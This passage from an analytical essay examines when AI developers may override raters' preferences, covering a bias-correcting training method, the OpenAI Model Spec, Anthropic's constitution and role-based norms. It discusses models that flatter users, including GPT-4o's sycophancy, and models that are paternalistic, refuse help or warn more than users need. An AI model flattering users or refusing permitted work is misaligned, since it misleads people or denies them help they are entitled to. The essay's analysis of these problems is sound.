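| Average length, small model (tokens) | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Average length, larger model (tokens) | 310 | 378 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names, and an automatic judge rated its answers about as highly as DPO's. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated raters followed the formula it assumes. Real raters may prefer longer answers to some questions and shorter answers to others, which a fixed bonus can't represent.

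With the real raters, the method removed about half of the added length. Nobody knows how much it should have removed, since some of the longer answers were better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained model predicted raters' choices more accurately when the answers differed in length. For the small model, this advantage was 12.6 percentage points after DPO and about 2 after BA-DPO. An older correction aimed only at length removed 77% of the added length, but the advantage became negative, a sign that the model had started to prefer short answers. BA-DPO avoided that overcorrection. However, the check measures only whether length still helps to predict raters' choices, not whether raters were wrong to care about it.

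The method also corrects only for features that the developer specifies. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected for only one of the two features of the names, the other stayed in the model. If the starting model already favours a feature, the default setting preserves that preference.

### What counts as a bias

The calculation works equally well whether a developer chooses to correct for a woman's signature, length, or a recommendation of a competitor's product. Hardly anyone would defend raters who prefer an answer because of the name at the bottom, but many would defend those who prefer a longer answer. A company that treated a preference for answers that recommend competitors' products as a bias would be cheating its users. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of which preferences to correct normative and want the people it affects to take part in it.

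They suggest estimating the missing number from a few raters known to be unbiased. For factual questions, a developer can find such raters by checking their answers. For length or warmth, it would first have to decide how long or warm a response should be, which is what it hoped to learn from the raters. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with choices in general, since many combinations of wants and errors can explain the same behaviour.

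### The published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published much of what they count as a fault in an answer. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent. Besides faithfulness to human intent, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values of minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

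*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to the runner's case. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it regards as a path to paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, it can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

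Informed preferences therefore help the model decide only what to mention, and the user still decides what to do. The model can tell the runner about the risk to their knee, because the runner would probably want to know, but it can't refuse to write a training plan on the grounds that a wiser runner would have withdrawn.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them, and to support their ties with other people. That version also made as many rules as possible easy to override, to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

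In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues describe flattery as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. They want Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out even white lies. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may have no wish to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their own skills might not endorse relying on Claude for it. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. Users can also ask for blunt or harsh feedback.

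The two companies therefore agree on most of the runner's case. The model should mention the risk, avoid a lecture and help with the plan if the runner goes ahead. They differ more in method. OpenAI relies mainly on principles and rules of action, as Mowshowitz describes it, and Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. *Claude’s new constitution* explains that Anthropic gives its reasons at length because it thinks this makes good values more likely to develop in training. Anthropic also accepts that Claude may not always live up to the document.

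Both leave the hard cases to the model's judgement. Suppose the runner goes ahead and asks the model every morning whether to train, as the knee slowly gets worse. The model has to decide how often to repeat the warning, which OpenAI wants it to raise "when appropriate". It also has to judge whether the runner would, on reflection, endorse relying on it this way. They might if the assistant works like a good coach, but perhaps not if they have stopped paying attention to their own pain. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

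The October revision dropped most of the Spec's rules on style, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Tone and length may therefore depend more on the model's judgement than before. This leaves the model free to adapt to each user, but it may also give raters' preferences more influence where a rule used to apply.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would give outsiders an independent standard for judging serious manipulation or discrimination. It would be less useful for deciding how firmly to discourage someone from running on sore knees, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't address.

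### Whether developers have the authority

Developers can reply that somebody has to choose. Before the runner has expressed any preference, the model must answer at some length and in some tone. A developer who follows raters still chooses who they are, when they judge and how much each click counts. OpenAI made choices of this kind when it added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, says that including such data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

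A developer can also have evidence that no single user has. The runner knows how their knee feels but not what happened to 10,000 other runners who got the same advice. If the developer has that evidence and ignores it because raters prefer cheerful answers, it shares responsibility for the resulting injuries.

Critics can answer that knowing more doesn't make a company impartial. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is an ordinary aim for a business, but it gives OpenAI a reason to have its model recommend a doctor more often than the user's health requires, and to call this care for the user. A company paid by subscription also has a reason to match users' preference for flattery rather than override it, when flattery keeps them subscribed.

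Competition partly protects users. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. But competition discourages the overrides that users dislike, whether or not those overrides are good for them. It does little to discourage flattering models, because the users they mislead are satisfied.

A model's mistaken taste is harder to escape than one person's. If one physiotherapist is too cautious, the runner can ask another, but someone who asks the same model again tomorrow will probably get the same caution, as will hundreds of millions of other people. Even a reasonable taste for brevity or emotional restraint, chosen in an office in San Francisco, could gradually reduce the differences between countries in how people give advice.

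Public consultation could help with this. OpenAI has compared public views of model behaviour with rankings made by a reasoning model that applied the Spec, and found that they largely agreed. It cautions that this model had already learned from human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from preferences the model shared with the public rather than from the Spec. The comparison also can't show what the company should do about people who disagree with the majority.

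Hidden corrections are the hardest to defend. The runner can argue with the model if it tells them to rest, but won't know to object if the developer has quietly reduced the reward for encouragement. Raters also can't object to corrections they don't know about. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating estimates of an individual rater's bias as personal data, since a developer could use them to judge the rater.

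### Publicity, reversibility and scope

One possible limit is that a developer should make only those overrides it could announce to the people affected. Thaler and Sunstein apply this test, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, to nudges. "We train the model to tell you about risks to your knee, even though people prefer answers that don't" passes easily. "We train the model not to mention business loans, because people like you borrow too much" fails, because anyone who heard it would go and look for the loans. Askell and colleagues similarly tell Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

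The test is stricter if the developer must actually make the announcement. Publishing a long document may not be enough. Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic considered its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to them. General rules also don't reveal particular corrections. A developer could publish a short list of the features it rewards less than raters do, with the effect of each, such as "Answers are about 10% shorter as a result." This would take little effort, and outsiders could check the list.

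Requiring only that overrides be public permits too much, because a company can openly announce a bad policy. A second limit would require that users be able to switch the override off. Training a model to favor short answers meets this requirement if the model still writes at length when asked, even though the developer can't remove that training for one person. Reversing an override after the event is less useful, because a new setting won't help once the runner has run on the injured knee.

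Some overrides should stay on even when a user wants them off, such as allergy warnings on a menu, because removing them risks other people's health. Settings that let users give up accuracy are also awkward. A writer can sensibly ask for only encouragement while finishing a draft, but someone who turns on "always agree with me" in January may have forgotten it when they ask about a mortgage in June. The setting could expire, or the model could remind them of it before a serious decision. Users can switch off only the overrides they know about, so an override has to be publicized to be reversible.

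A third limit would let developers override raters on facts but not on values. This resembles weak paternalism, which corrects people's means but leaves their ends alone, so a runner who would accept a limp for the sake of the race could still make that choice. The limit also fits the evidence on confidence, since a model can use the tone raters prefer and still base its stated probabilities on its record of accuracy.

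The limit is harder to apply when a statement combines a fact and a value, as "You shouldn't run" does. The model could separate them by describing what usually happens to people who race on such an injury, and then asking how much this race matters. It can sometimes do the same with judgements of quality. Whether a novel's opening is dull is partly a matter of taste, but the model can also predict whether most agents would stop reading, and that prediction could be right or wrong.

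Even a model that sticks to facts has to choose which ones to give and which to put first, and its values will affect that choice. Limiting overrides to questions of fact also lets a developer "correct" raters when the developer is the one who is wrong. To prevent this, the limit would have to require evidence that the model is more accurate than the raters on that kind of question. The limit also doesn't cover the letter meant to wound a neighbour, where the reason for an override is harm to someone else.

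### Norms for a role

These limits all start from raters' preferences and define when a developer may depart from them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues instead propose that developers align an AI system with the normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate and agree on them.

On this view, a rater's choice is evidence of whether an answer met the standard. A good assistant mentions a serious risk to the knee and then helps, so an answer that hides the risk falls short however many people prefer it. The developer doesn't need to claim that the runner's "true self" wanted the warning. Standards can also vary by role, so a companion in a game may flatter the player's character, even though a tutor who praised every wrong answer would be doing the job badly.

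OpenAI has moved a little in this direction. Newsroom America reports that its idea of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. But both companies wrote their documents themselves, which falls well short of the negotiation Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

One objection is that the role of general-purpose assistant is too new and too broad to have settled norms. A friend may cheer the runner on, a physiotherapist has to warn them, and a coach does some of each. An assistant gets the same question without clearly having any of these roles, so whoever writes its standard decides how much it should warn, and the dispute is again about the developer's authority.

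Established norms can also be paternalistic. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. An assistant aligned with the earlier norms would have hidden the diagnosis and still been considered a good one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that patients never agreed to those norms, which is why they want everyone affected to take part in setting norms. But hundreds of millions of users can't all meet to negotiate, and their representatives would still have to overrule some people.

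Users can partly choose how a model overrides a preference by naming the role they want it to play. If a runner writes "be my coach", the model can better judge how hard to push and when to tell them to stop. A runner who names no role will get the developer's default.
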